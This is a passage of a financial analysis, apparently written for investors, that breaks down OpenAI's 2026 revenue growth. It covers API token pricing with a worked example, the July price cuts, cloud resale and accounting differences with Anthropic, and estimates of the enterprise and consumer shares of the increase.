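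Within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%, 董 reports. The speed of the response suggests that Anthropic saw a real risk of losing programmers to OpenAI.

Ramp's adoption data show no general move away from Anthropic. After its July gain, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by another 0.34 percentage points in August, to 43.8%, while OpenAI's share rose by only 0.09 points. This doesn't rule out switching, because Ramp still counts a business as an Anthropic customer if it has moved nearly all its coding work to Codex but kept one Claude subscription. Kharazian's growth figures are more useful because they measure spending. The figure was 82 for OpenAI and only slightly lower for Anthropic, at 76, so businesses were spending much more on both.

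Anthropic's total revenue supports the same conclusion. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, while some of its customers were supposedly looking for an alternative. The two companies count cloud sales differently, but Anthropic's revenue would have grown under either method.

Switching could still have mattered to OpenAI because Anthropic is so large. Three percent of Anthropic's $65 billion is about $2 billion a year. If customers had moved all of that to OpenAI in July, it would have made up about a third of the roughly $6 billion in run rate that OpenAI added that month. But OpenAI would have received less, since customers who left because of high bills were hoping to pay less for the same work.

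## API sales to developers and through cloud companies

Cursor and other software firms that build products on OpenAI's models buy access to the models through the API. They pay for every token, with no monthly allowance.

### How OpenAI calculates an API bill

OpenAI sets separate prices for input, cached input and output. Input is the text a customer's program sends to the model, and output is the text the model writes. Cached input is input the model has processed recently, such as instructions sent with every request. OpenAI charges much less for it because it can reuse the earlier work.

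With tokens counted in millions, the formula is:

bill = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

Suppose an online shop's assistant answers 100,000 questions a month. Each request contains 8,000 tokens of instructions and product details that never change, plus 2,000 tokens about the customer and the question. The model writes a 500-token reply. The table shows the bill on GPT-5.6 Sol at the July prices listed in *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

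| | Tokens per month | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200 million | $5.00 | $1,000 |
| Cached input | 800 million | $0.50 | $400 |
| Output | 50 million | $30.00 | $1,500 |
| Total | 1.05 billion | | $2,900 |

Output makes up less than 5% of the tokens but more than half of the bill. Without the discount on cached input, the shop would pay $6,500.

OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for reuse, according to launch terms that Willison quotes. The shop rarely pays this because its instructions stay the same, but the charge applies at every step of a job done by an agent such as Codex, because the agent's record of the job keeps growing. With that charge and July's 90% discount on cached input, the 20-step repair to the shop's sales tax would cost about $1.57 on Sol, compared with $1.25 under the larger discount OpenAI offered in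 October.

### Tokens processed and revenue

In October 2025, OpenAI said its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. By March 31, 2026, OpenAI said the figure was more than 15 billion. It doesn't seem to have published a newer one, and its March announcement didn't include API revenue or the number of developers.

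Token counts are a poor guide to revenue. GPT-5.6's launch prices ranged from 10 cents per million tokens for cached input on Luna to $30 for output on Sol.

The March figures give a rough upper limit on API revenue. After subtracting an estimated $225 million from seats, enterprise revenue was about $575 million a month. If that includes all API sales, the API brought in at most $6.9 billion a year, or 88 cents per million tokens. The limit rises to about $8 billion a year if enterprise was 45% of revenue rather than 40%. The actual amount was probably lower, because the remaining enterprise revenue also includes credits and more expensive Enterprise seats.

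The only figure for API growth during the period comes from Altman. He wrote on X in January 2026 that the API business had added over $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in the past month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. He did not give the API's total recurring revenue.

A billion dollars was a large part of OpenAI's growth at the time, when the company's total run rate was growing by about $1.8 billion a month in January and February. The month Altman described probably began in December, though, so some of the increase may already be in the year-end figure. API growth may also have slowed by March, since OpenAI's total run rate hardly rose that month.

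Neither OpenAI nor anyone else seems to have published total API revenue for August. Sacra describes how OpenAI sells the API and lists its prices, but doesn't give revenue for it.

### The price cuts of July 30

On July 30, three weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged.

In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI attributed the price cuts to lower running costs. Under human direction, Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which helped reduce the cost of serving Sol by 20%. Competition probably mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. By mid-August, prices for leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter in a month, according to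 an index that Benzinga cites.

To keep revenue level after a price cut, usage has to multiply by the old price divided by the new one. That means 1.25 times the usage for Terra (1 ÷ 0.8) and five times for Luna (1 ÷ 0.2). The table applies this to the shop's assistant.

| Model | Monthly bill before July 30 | Monthly bill after | Questions needed to keep OpenAI's revenue level |
|---|---|---|---|
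| Sol | $2,900 | $2,900 | 100,000 |
| Terra | $1,450 | $1,160 | 125,000 |
| Luna | $580 | $116 | 500,000 |

The shop's customers won't ask five times as many questions just because the answers are cheaper. But the shop might start using Luna for work that was too expensive before, such as sorting every product review by complaint.

OpenAI was counting on this kind of new use. The day after the cuts, the company argued in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that more work becomes worth doing when AI costs less, and that wider adoption brings in revenue. Friar wrote that the new prices would "expand the range of work that becomes practical", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*. One encouraging example, though OpenAI chose it for its own announcement, came from an executive at Replit, a coding platform, who said Luna was making possible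 products that Replit had not expected to build for a long time.

Cheaper models can also take sales from more expensive ones. If the shop moves its assistant from Sol to Luna, OpenAI's monthly revenue from it falls from $2,900 to $116, and the assistant would have to answer 25 times as many questions for OpenAI to earn the same amount. GPT-5.5 customers had a similar option from July 9, when Terra launched at half the cost, according to Amazon (2026). A customer who switched and did the same work was paying 60% less by the end of the month. But if the shop had been using a competitor's model, all $116 would be new revenue for OpenAI.

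On July 30, OpenAI introduced Fast mode for Sol in the API, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and costs twice as much. This could have raised customers' bills, but Fast mode replaced an existing option called Priority Processing, so some customers were already paying extra for speed.

How much the lower prices affected the August run rate depends partly on how many days of revenue OpenAI counted. OpenAI multiplied four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which describes the method more specifically than Landymore does. The article relies on a report by The Information from when the run rate was about $25 billion. If OpenAI still used four weeks in August, and the last of them ended on August 13, the lower prices applied for 15 of the 28 days. If the $40 billion was the run rate at the end of July, they applied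 for only two.

OpenAI has not published its revenue by model. If Terra was bringing in $3 billion a year before the cuts and Luna $1 billion, OpenAI would lose $600 million a year from Terra and $800 million from Luna, assuming no change in usage. A four-week window ending on August 13 would show slightly more than half of that loss, about $750 million, which is less than 2% of $40 billion.

The cuts therefore probably had little effect on the August figure, and may have lowered it slightly. Existing customers start paying less immediately, while companies need time to build new products around a cheaper model. The run rate still reached about $50 billion in September, so lower prices did not stop OpenAI's growth. A promotion also cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third from August 21, according to another forum post, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. That was too late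 to affect Bloomberg's report.

### Sales through Microsoft and Amazon

Developers can also buy OpenAI's models from a cloud company. Many large businesses already run their software on a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure, and they can buy AI there without approving and paying another supplier.

Until 2026, Microsoft had the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models. OpenAI received 20 cents of every $1 customers spent on its models through a cloud partner and counted only that share as revenue, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026).

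Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on April 27. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would no longer pay OpenAI a share of its revenue, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models until 2032, but OpenAI can now give other companies the same rights. OpenAI still has to pay Microsoft a percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total that Sacra puts at $38 billion. These payments don't reduce OpenAI's run rate, because OpenAI calculates it before deducting them.

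Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave up the Azure money to reach customers of other clouds. The most important of those clouds was Amazon's AWS. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leans on AWS Bedrock for the future of business AI adoption*, Dresser told staff that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is an AWS service that gives companies access to AI models from several developers. Dresser also called demand since the Amazon partnership was announced in February "frankly staggering", but EMARKETER gives no sales figure.

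OpenAI (2026) opened a limited preview on AWS on April 28, the day after the Microsoft announcement. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex followed on Bedrock in June, and all three GPT-5.6 models on July 9. The models cost the same on Bedrock as from OpenAI, and AWS matched the July 30 price cuts (*Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026). Spending on them counts toward any minimum a customer has promised to spend with AWS. A company that has committed $10 million and is likely to fall short can spend the remainder on OpenAI's models at no extra cost.

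Sales through Amazon could have contributed to OpenAI's growth in July and August, but neither company has published how much OpenAI earns from them. Customers had been able to buy OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock for at most two and a half months when Bloomberg's report came out.

### What each company records from a $100 sale

A company that sells through a partner records the customer's full payment (gross accounting) if it is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. If it is an agent arranging the sale for someone else, it records only the part it keeps (net accounting). Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says that two companies with the same business model can come to different conclusions about which method applies.

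When a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic considers itself the principal, so it records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. That cut averages about 16%, according to a Reuters analysis carried by KSL. The table shows what happens to a $100 payment in several kinds of sale, before the cost of running the models.

| Sale for $100 | Revenue recorded | Paid to the partner | Left for the AI company |
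|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model, through a cloud company | $100 | $16 | $84 |
| OpenAI's model through Azure, old agreement | $20 | Nothing | $20 |
| OpenAI's model through Azure, new agreement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI's model, directly from OpenAI | $100 | $20 to Microsoft | $80 |

If OpenAI had recorded an old $100 Azure sale by Anthropic's method, it would have shown $100 in revenue and $80 in expenses, instead of $20 in revenue. It would still have had $20 left.

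The table leaves out OpenAI's sales through Amazon because the companies have not published how they split the revenue. It is also unclear how OpenAI records these sales. KSL's report says OpenAI does not include revenue from sales through partners such as AWS and Google Cloud, while Mills says OpenAI records its own share of certain partner sales. Mills's account is more plausible, since OpenAI would have little reason to leave out money it receives.

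### Why the comparison with Anthropic is difficult

A source quoted by Axios said Anthropic's reported run rate of $65 billion would be only 6% to 10% lower on a net basis. Reuters' numbers support this, since sales through cloud partners accounted for about half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and 16% of half is 8%.

OpenAI's figure would change much more, because the company kept so little of each Azure sale. Albergotti reported in April that gross accounting would add up to $8 billion to its run rate, then about $25 billion. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* estimates that February's $25 billion would have been about $35 billion on a gross basis. Those estimates imply a gross figure 32% to 40% higher than the one OpenAI reported.

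The next table assumes that the same percentages applied in August.

| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $40 billion | $65 billion | $25 billion |
| Both net | $40 billion | $58.5 billion to $61 billion | $18.5 billion to $21 billion |
| Both gross | $53 billion to $56 billion | $65 billion | $9 billion to $12 billion |

Anthropic is ahead by every method, but its lead shrinks by more than half if both companies use gross accounting. The gross estimate for OpenAI is the least certain number in the table because it depends on Azure sales that neither company publishes.

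Anthropic also had more recognized revenue in the second quarter, reporting $11.5 billion compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Reducing Anthropic's revenue by 8% would still leave $10.6 billion.

The spring estimates also make Mills' explanation of September's $70 billion figure more believable. Sacra's gross figure for February is 1.4 times OpenAI's reported one, and 1.4 times September's $50 billion is $70 billion. An investor could have reached that number by assuming that cloud sales had grown at the same rate as the rest of OpenAI's business. The number could also have come from the simpler mistake of adding 70% to the August figure, which gives nearly the same result.

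OpenAI's run rate also understates how much customers spend on its models. If its share of Azure sales was worth $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year in the spring, as the two estimates imply, customers were paying Microsoft $10 billion to $12.5 billion a year. OpenAI no longer receives a share of those sales under the new agreement.

Customers who switch from Azure to buying directly from OpenAI can therefore raise OpenAI's revenue without using its models more. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on OpenAI's models through Azure, then spends the same amount directly with OpenAI. Its Azure spending added $240 to OpenAI's annual run rate under the old agreement, and its direct spending adds $1,200. Some of OpenAI's API growth since April may have come from such switches, especially as OpenAI now has more reason to encourage them. No one has published how many customers have switched.

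### What the run rate leaves out

Sacra, which writes for investors, says the run rate excludes Microsoft licensing revenue and large one-time deals. It gives no source, but the statement matches what OpenAI told CNBC in June 2025. *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth* (Willison, 2025) quotes the CNBC report, in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the $10 billion figure included consumer products, ChatGPT's business products and the API, but excluded Microsoft licensing revenue and large one-time deals.

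OpenAI doesn't seem to have repeated the statement for its 2026 figures, and its treatment of Microsoft may have changed. The Information reported in the spring that OpenAI counted its 20% share of Azure sales as revenue, and later that the August figure still included that money. "Licensing revenue" may have meant something else in 2025, such as payments for using OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own products. Otherwise, OpenAI must have started including its share of Azure sales after June 2025.

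The December total of $21.4 billion and the later total of $40 billion probably treat Azure sales the same way. The Information supplied the December figure and the later accounts of what OpenAI counts, and it did not report any change in between. If only the $40 billion included the Azure share, the new definition would account for $2 billion to $2.5 billion of the increase, or 11% to 13%, which is more than advertising added.

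## How much of the increase each source explains

OpenAI has never published its run rate by product, but it has said several times how its revenue splits between enterprise and consumer customers, and executives have given growth rates for the summer. Based on these figures, roughly 60% of the increase came from enterprise customers and 40% from consumers.

### The enterprise share at the start and in August

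OpenAI CFO Friar told shareholders on August 14 that consumers accounted for 60% of revenue at the start of 2026 and enterprise customers for 40%, according to a person at the meeting quoted in TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. By the day of the meeting, enterprise revenue had passed consumer revenue, months earlier than OpenAI had forecast.

That account is secondhand, and TNW seems to have misstated another figure by calling the $40 billion run rate double its level a year earlier instead of its level at the end of 2025. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's third-quarter sales were nearly three times those of a year earlier, so the run rate in August 2025 was probably closer to a third of $40 billion. The 60-40 split is more credible because it fits what OpenAI itself published. In April, Dresser said enterprise made up more than 40% of revenue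 and expected it to equal consumer revenue by the end of 2026.

Several later statements agree that enterprise reached about half of revenue. Sacra puts it above 50%. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) reports that Brockman said the same publicly on November 4, and *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) says enterprise passed half in the third quarter. Friar described enterprise and consumer revenue as equal in her November 10 interview, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The exception is Axios, which still reported in the second half of August that OpenAI was "on track" to pass half by year end, but this seems to repeat the spring forecast.

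| Date in 2026 | Enterprise share of revenue | Who said it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 40% | Friar, cited by TNW |
| April 8 | More than 40% | Dresser |
| August 14 | More than half | Friar, cited by TNW |
| November 4 | More than half | Brockman, cited by 吕 |
| November 10 | Half | Friar, cited by 财联社 |

Friar's "60-40" could describe December's run rate or sales over a longer period. If it was an average for late 2025 and enterprise was already growing faster, its share in December was a little above 40%.

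### Enterprise revenue almost certainly includes the API

"Enterprise" probably includes API sales, though none of these statements defines the term. Friar's two shares add up to 100%, so API sales must be in one of them, and it would be strange to call them consumer revenue. Dresser listed API traffic and Cursor, an API customer, among the signs of enterprise momentum. Sacra also groups API fees with OpenAI's revenue from businesses.

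The size of the enterprise share also suggests that API revenue was substantial. Seats probably supplied only about a quarter of enterprise revenue in March, and the rest is hard to explain without the API.

The calculations below therefore count API sales as enterprise revenue. Hobbyists' API bills might count as consumer revenue, but they are probably too small to matter here. Codex revenue is split between consumer and enterprise, depending on who pays.

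### July and the first half of August

OpenAI's total run rate rose more than 20% from June to July and its enterprise revenue rose 32%, according to Asia Business Daily's description of a memo by Brockman. Friar later gave the figures as 20% and 32% at a Goldman Sachs conference, 杨 reports in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. She said the consumer business was also growing at a fairly good pace, but gave no number.

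Consumer growth can be calculated from enterprise growth, total growth and the enterprise share of revenue in June. Suppose the run rate in June was $100, with $40 from enterprise and $60 from consumers. Enterprise grows 32%, which adds $12.80, and the total grows 20%, which adds $20. Enterprise therefore supplies 64% of the increase, and consumers supply the other $7.20, which is growth of 12% on their $60.

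Sacra puts growth over the longer period, from the end of June to mid-August, at 35% in total and 50% for enterprise. Friar announced the 35% figure at a staff meeting, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) dates to August 19. The next table applies the same method to both periods. The growth rates behind it are reported, the June shares in the top row are assumed, and the other figures are calculated from these.

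| Enterprise share of the run rate in June | 40% | 45% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise part of July's increase | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Consumer growth in July | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Enterprise part of the increase to mid-August | 57% | 64% | 71% |
| Consumer growth to mid-August | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| Enterprise share of the run rate in mid-August | 44% | 50% | 56% |

Enterprise supplied most of the summer's growth in every column. The July percentages depend on the total's exact growth rate, which Brockman gave only as "more than" 20%. If the total grew 22%, enterprise's share in the middle column falls from 72% to 65%.

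Enterprise's growth lead over consumer seems to have narrowed in August. Enterprise revenue went from 32% to 50% above its June level, which means it grew about 14% after the end of July, while consumer revenue grew about 11% over the same weeks in all three columns. Rounding could account for some of the narrowing. Business customers may also have reacted to GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work right away while consumers took longer, but OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

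### Which June share is right

If Friar was right on August 14 that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, enterprise's share in June must have been at least 45%, because a smaller share would not have reached half by mid-August.

Her own figures from November suggest a lower share. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up from $6.7 billion in the second quarter. Friar said that enterprise revenue had doubled from one quarter to the next, and that consumer sales had risen 20%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Call enterprise sales in the second quarter E, in billions of dollars. Consumer sales were then 6.7 − E, and the third quarter gives:

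2E + 1.2 × (6.7 − E) = 10

Enterprise revenue was therefore $2.45 billion in the second quarter, or 37% of the total, and $4.9 billion in the third. Consumer revenue was $4.25 billion in the second quarter and $5.1 billion in the third. The two third-quarter amounts are almost equal, as Friar said, which is a good sign that her figures are consistent with each other.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
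|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | $2.3 billion | $2.45 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Consumer | $3.4 billion | $4.25 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Total (reported) | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Enterprise share | 40% (assumed) | 37% | 49% |

The drop in enterprise's share of revenue from 40% to 37% looks odd because OpenAI was describing enterprise as its fastest-growing business. The Azure money probably explains much of the drop. This $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year was reportedly still in the August run rate but mostly missing from second-quarter sales. If OpenAI counts it as enterprise revenue, adding it back raises the second-quarter share to 41% or 42%. The share at the end of June could also easily have been a couple of points higher than the average for the quarter.

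The mismatch may also arise because the equation above mixes two measures. OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise *run rate* had doubled in the third quarter, and Friar may have meant the run rate too. A June share of 40% to 45% covers most of these possibilities. The amounts below use 45% because the upper end fits better with what Friar told shareholders.

### From December to August

For the whole period, the enterprise part of the increase depends on its share at each end:

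enterprise part = (final share × final run rate − starting share × starting run rate) ÷ total increase

When the run rate exactly doubles, a source's share of the increase is twice its final share of the run rate minus its starting share. By Friar's figures, enterprise's share was 40% at the start and 50% in August, so it supplied 2 × 50% − 40% = 60% of the increase. That corresponds to enterprise growing from $8 billion to $20 billion, while consumer grew from $12 billion to $20 billion.

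The next table adds two less likely shares, both of them assumptions. The starting share of 30% allows for the chance that Friar was describing the first weeks of 2026, after a fast rise, rather than December. The final share of 45% allows for the chance that she was too optimistic with shareholders about enterprise's progress. The first figure in each cell uses Friar's rounded starting run rate of $20 billion, and the figure in brackets uses The Information's $21.4 billion.

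| Enterprise share at the end of 2025 | 45% in August | 50% in August |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% (62%) | 70% (73%) |
| 40% | 50% (51%) | 60% (62%) |

Using the higher starting run rate makes little difference to the percentages, but it reduces the total increase from $20 billion to $18.6 billion. Enterprise's contribution falls from $12 billion to $11.4 billion, and consumers' contribution falls from $8 billion to $7.2 billion.

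The result is much more sensitive to enterprise's share of August revenue. Each extra percentage point in that share adds two points to enterprise's share of the increase. Friar said only that enterprise was ahead. If it was ahead by 55 to 45, it supplied 70% of the increase.

A lead that large is unlikely, judging by third-quarter sales. The quarter's midpoint, August 15 or 16, was almost exactly when Bloomberg published its report, and sales of $10 billion in a quarter equal an annual pace of $40 billion. If revenue rose fairly evenly from July to September, the split of the quarter's sales should be close to the split in mid-August. According to Friar's November figures, the quarter's sales were 49% enterprise and 51% consumer. If enterprise's share in mid-August was also 49%, it would account for 58% of the increase.

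Benzinga instead measured growth from the $24 billion pace OpenAI announced in March to the $40 billion pace in August. Enterprise was at least 40% of the March figure, or $9.6 billion. If it was half of the August figure, it supplied $10.4 billion of the $16 billion increase, or 65%. This estimate doesn't depend on Friar's recollection of how the year started, but it still depends on enterprise's share in August.

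### Dividing the consumer part

Consumers added about $8 billion, or $7.2 billion measured from the higher starting point. Advertising accounted for $0.8 billion to $1 billion of that, depending on whether its pace is measured in mid-August or at the end of the month. TNW describes advertising as approaching $1 billion on August 14, which suggests a figure in the upper half of that range. The rest came from subscriptions and the credits that subscribers buy.

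| Source | Added run rate | Part of the increase | How the figure was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, including the API | $11.4 billion to $12 billion | 60% to 62% | Calculated from Friar's shares |
| Consumer subscriptions and credits | $6.2 billion to $7.2 billion | 33% to 36% | What remains |
| Advertising | $0.8 billion to $1 billion | 4% to 5% | Reported, adjusted for the date |

Any errors in the other two rows carry over into the subscription row. For example, if enterprise was actually 52% of revenue in August, subscriptions added about $800 million less than shown.

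A consumer run rate of $20 billion is also near the highest figure consistent with the subscriber numbers. If $1 billion of that came from ads, subscribers were paying the other $19 billion, or nearly $1.6 billion a month. That averages $22.60 each if ChatGPT had 70 million consumer subscribers in August, or almost $25 if it had 64 million. Plus costs $20 a month and Go costs less, so an average this high would require a fair number of people to be on Pro or buying credits. If they weren't, either the enterprise share was a few points higher than half or there were more subscribers than the December total suggests.

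Some of this money probably came from people who upgraded to Pro to use Codex, so it is also part of the growth from coding. Bloomberg's sources, who credited coding software first, may have meant these subscribers as well as companies.

### Why the enterprise part can't be divided further

The published numbers aren't enough to determine how much of the $12 billion came from seats, from Codex and from the API.

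The contribution from new business seats is the easiest to estimate. If the number of seats kept rising at its winter pace, new ones accounted for $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion of the increase by August. That leaves more than $10 billion for credits, Codex-only seats, large contracts and the API, but there is no evidence of how much came from each. The table shows two hypothetical splits.

| | Mostly credits and contracts | Mostly API |
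|---|---|---|
| New seats at standard prices | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Credits, Codex-only seats and large contracts | $7.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| API sales | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Total | $12 billion | $12 billion |

Both are consistent with everything OpenAI has disclosed, including the only API growth figure from the period, Altman's $1 billion in one month around the turn of the year. Both are also consistent with the limit on API revenue in March, because nobody has published a total for August.

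Codex has no separate row because it brings in money through all three sources. In the first column, Codex might account for well over half of the enterprise increase. In the second, it might account for a fifth, and customers such as Cursor would supply more coding revenue than Codex does.

Friar's explanations don't narrow these estimates much. In November she credited coding and cybersecurity products and Dots, OpenAI's persistent assistants, but Dots came out in late September and can't have affected the August figure. According to DoNews, she also said that OpenAI's business with small and medium-sized companies had grown more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. Small companies mostly buy the Business plan, so the estimate for seats may be too low. But half of that quarter came after Bloomberg's report, and small companies also use credits and the API.

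She told shareholders in August that enterprise customers no longer let staff spend freely on AI and were watching what they got for each dollar. She also said the newest model was 54% more efficient on coding tasks done by agents. Customers pay less for a job when it needs fewer tokens, so coding revenue could grow that summer only if they gave the models much more work.

Some outside evidence suggests that API customers increased their usage enough to offset OpenAI's July 30 price cuts. Benzinga reports an analysis by the investment bank TD Cowen of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. After the cuts, revenue on OpenRouter rose 34% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% for Terra, compared with the seven days before. If customers everywhere responded the same way, the cuts slightly raised the August run rate instead of lowering it.

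However, OpenRouter is a poor sample of OpenAI's customers. Its users can change models with a line of code and tend to follow prices closely, but a bank will not rebuild a tested system in a week. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. TD Cowen found that use of Luna rose about 14-fold. At a fifth of the old price, that should have multiplied revenue by 2.8, not 1.34, unless the new work used mostly cheap cached input or the analysts compared different days.

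### Did consumers drive the growth instead?

Consumers supplied 60% of revenue when the year began, so they would have supplied 60% of the increase if consumer and business revenue had both doubled. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether rapid consumer growth has been overlooked because of the attention to coding agents and enterprise deals.

The best published evidence for this is in a September article by Mills, who reported that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Enterprise revenue grew even more that quarter. Mills put its growth at over 100%, compared with more than 70% for total revenue, and OpenAI and Friar have since said it doubled. The next table applies those rates, assuming June ended at $29.6 billion with a 45% enterprise share.

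| Run rate | End of 2025 | End of June | Mid-August | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | $8.0 billion | $13.3 billion | $20.0 billion | $26.6 billion |
| Consumer | $12.0 billion | $16.3 billion | $20.0 billion | $23.7 billion |
| Total | $20.0 billion | $29.6 billion | $40.0 billion | $50.3 billion |

Consumers added $7.4 billion in the third quarter, and enterprise customers added $13.3 billion. Half of the consumer amount, $3.7 billion, came before Bloomberg's report. The other half came in the six weeks after it, so it did not help OpenAI reach $40 billion.

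The comparison with 2025 may still be right. If the consumer run rate ended 2025 at $12 billion, it would have risen by less than $7.4 billion that year if it started above $4.6 billion, about three-quarters of OpenAI's total at the time. Using The Information's higher figure for December, it would have had to start above $5.4 billion, or 90% of the total, which is harder to believe. The same article gave the mistaken $70 billion run rate, so the consumer amount could have been too high as well.

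The evidence that consumers were the main source of growth is stronger for the first half of the year. By the quarterly estimates above, consumer revenue rose by about $850 million between the first quarter and the second, while enterprise revenue rose by less than $200 million. Consumers would therefore have supplied more than 80% of the second quarter's growth. Part of the gap is again due to the loss of the Azure money, which was worth $500 million to $600 million a quarter until it stopped. Excluding that money, enterprise sales grew by roughly 40%, faster than consumer sales, but total enterprise revenue hardly rose.

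Brockman called the first half of the year quite difficult, which fits a weak period for enterprise. 吕 writes that OpenAI was behind Anthropic among businesses at the time and that Codex was attracting limited attention. In the run-rate table, enterprise accounts for $5.3 billion of the $9.6 billion added by the end of June. If enterprise's share of the June run rate was instead 40%, it added $3.8 billion, and consumers supplied 60% of the first-half increase. So consumers may well have been the main source of growth until July.

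Consumers did not supply more than half of the increase over the whole period, unless Friar misinformed shareholders. Enterprise started at 40% of revenue, so consumers could have supplied more than half of the increase only if enterprise was still below 45% in August. Friar said it was above 50%, and the even split of third-quarter sales supports her figure to within a few points. Quarterly sales rose by $4.3 billion between the first quarter and the third. Enterprise supplied about $2.6 billion of that, or 61%, nearly the same as its share of the increase in the run rate.
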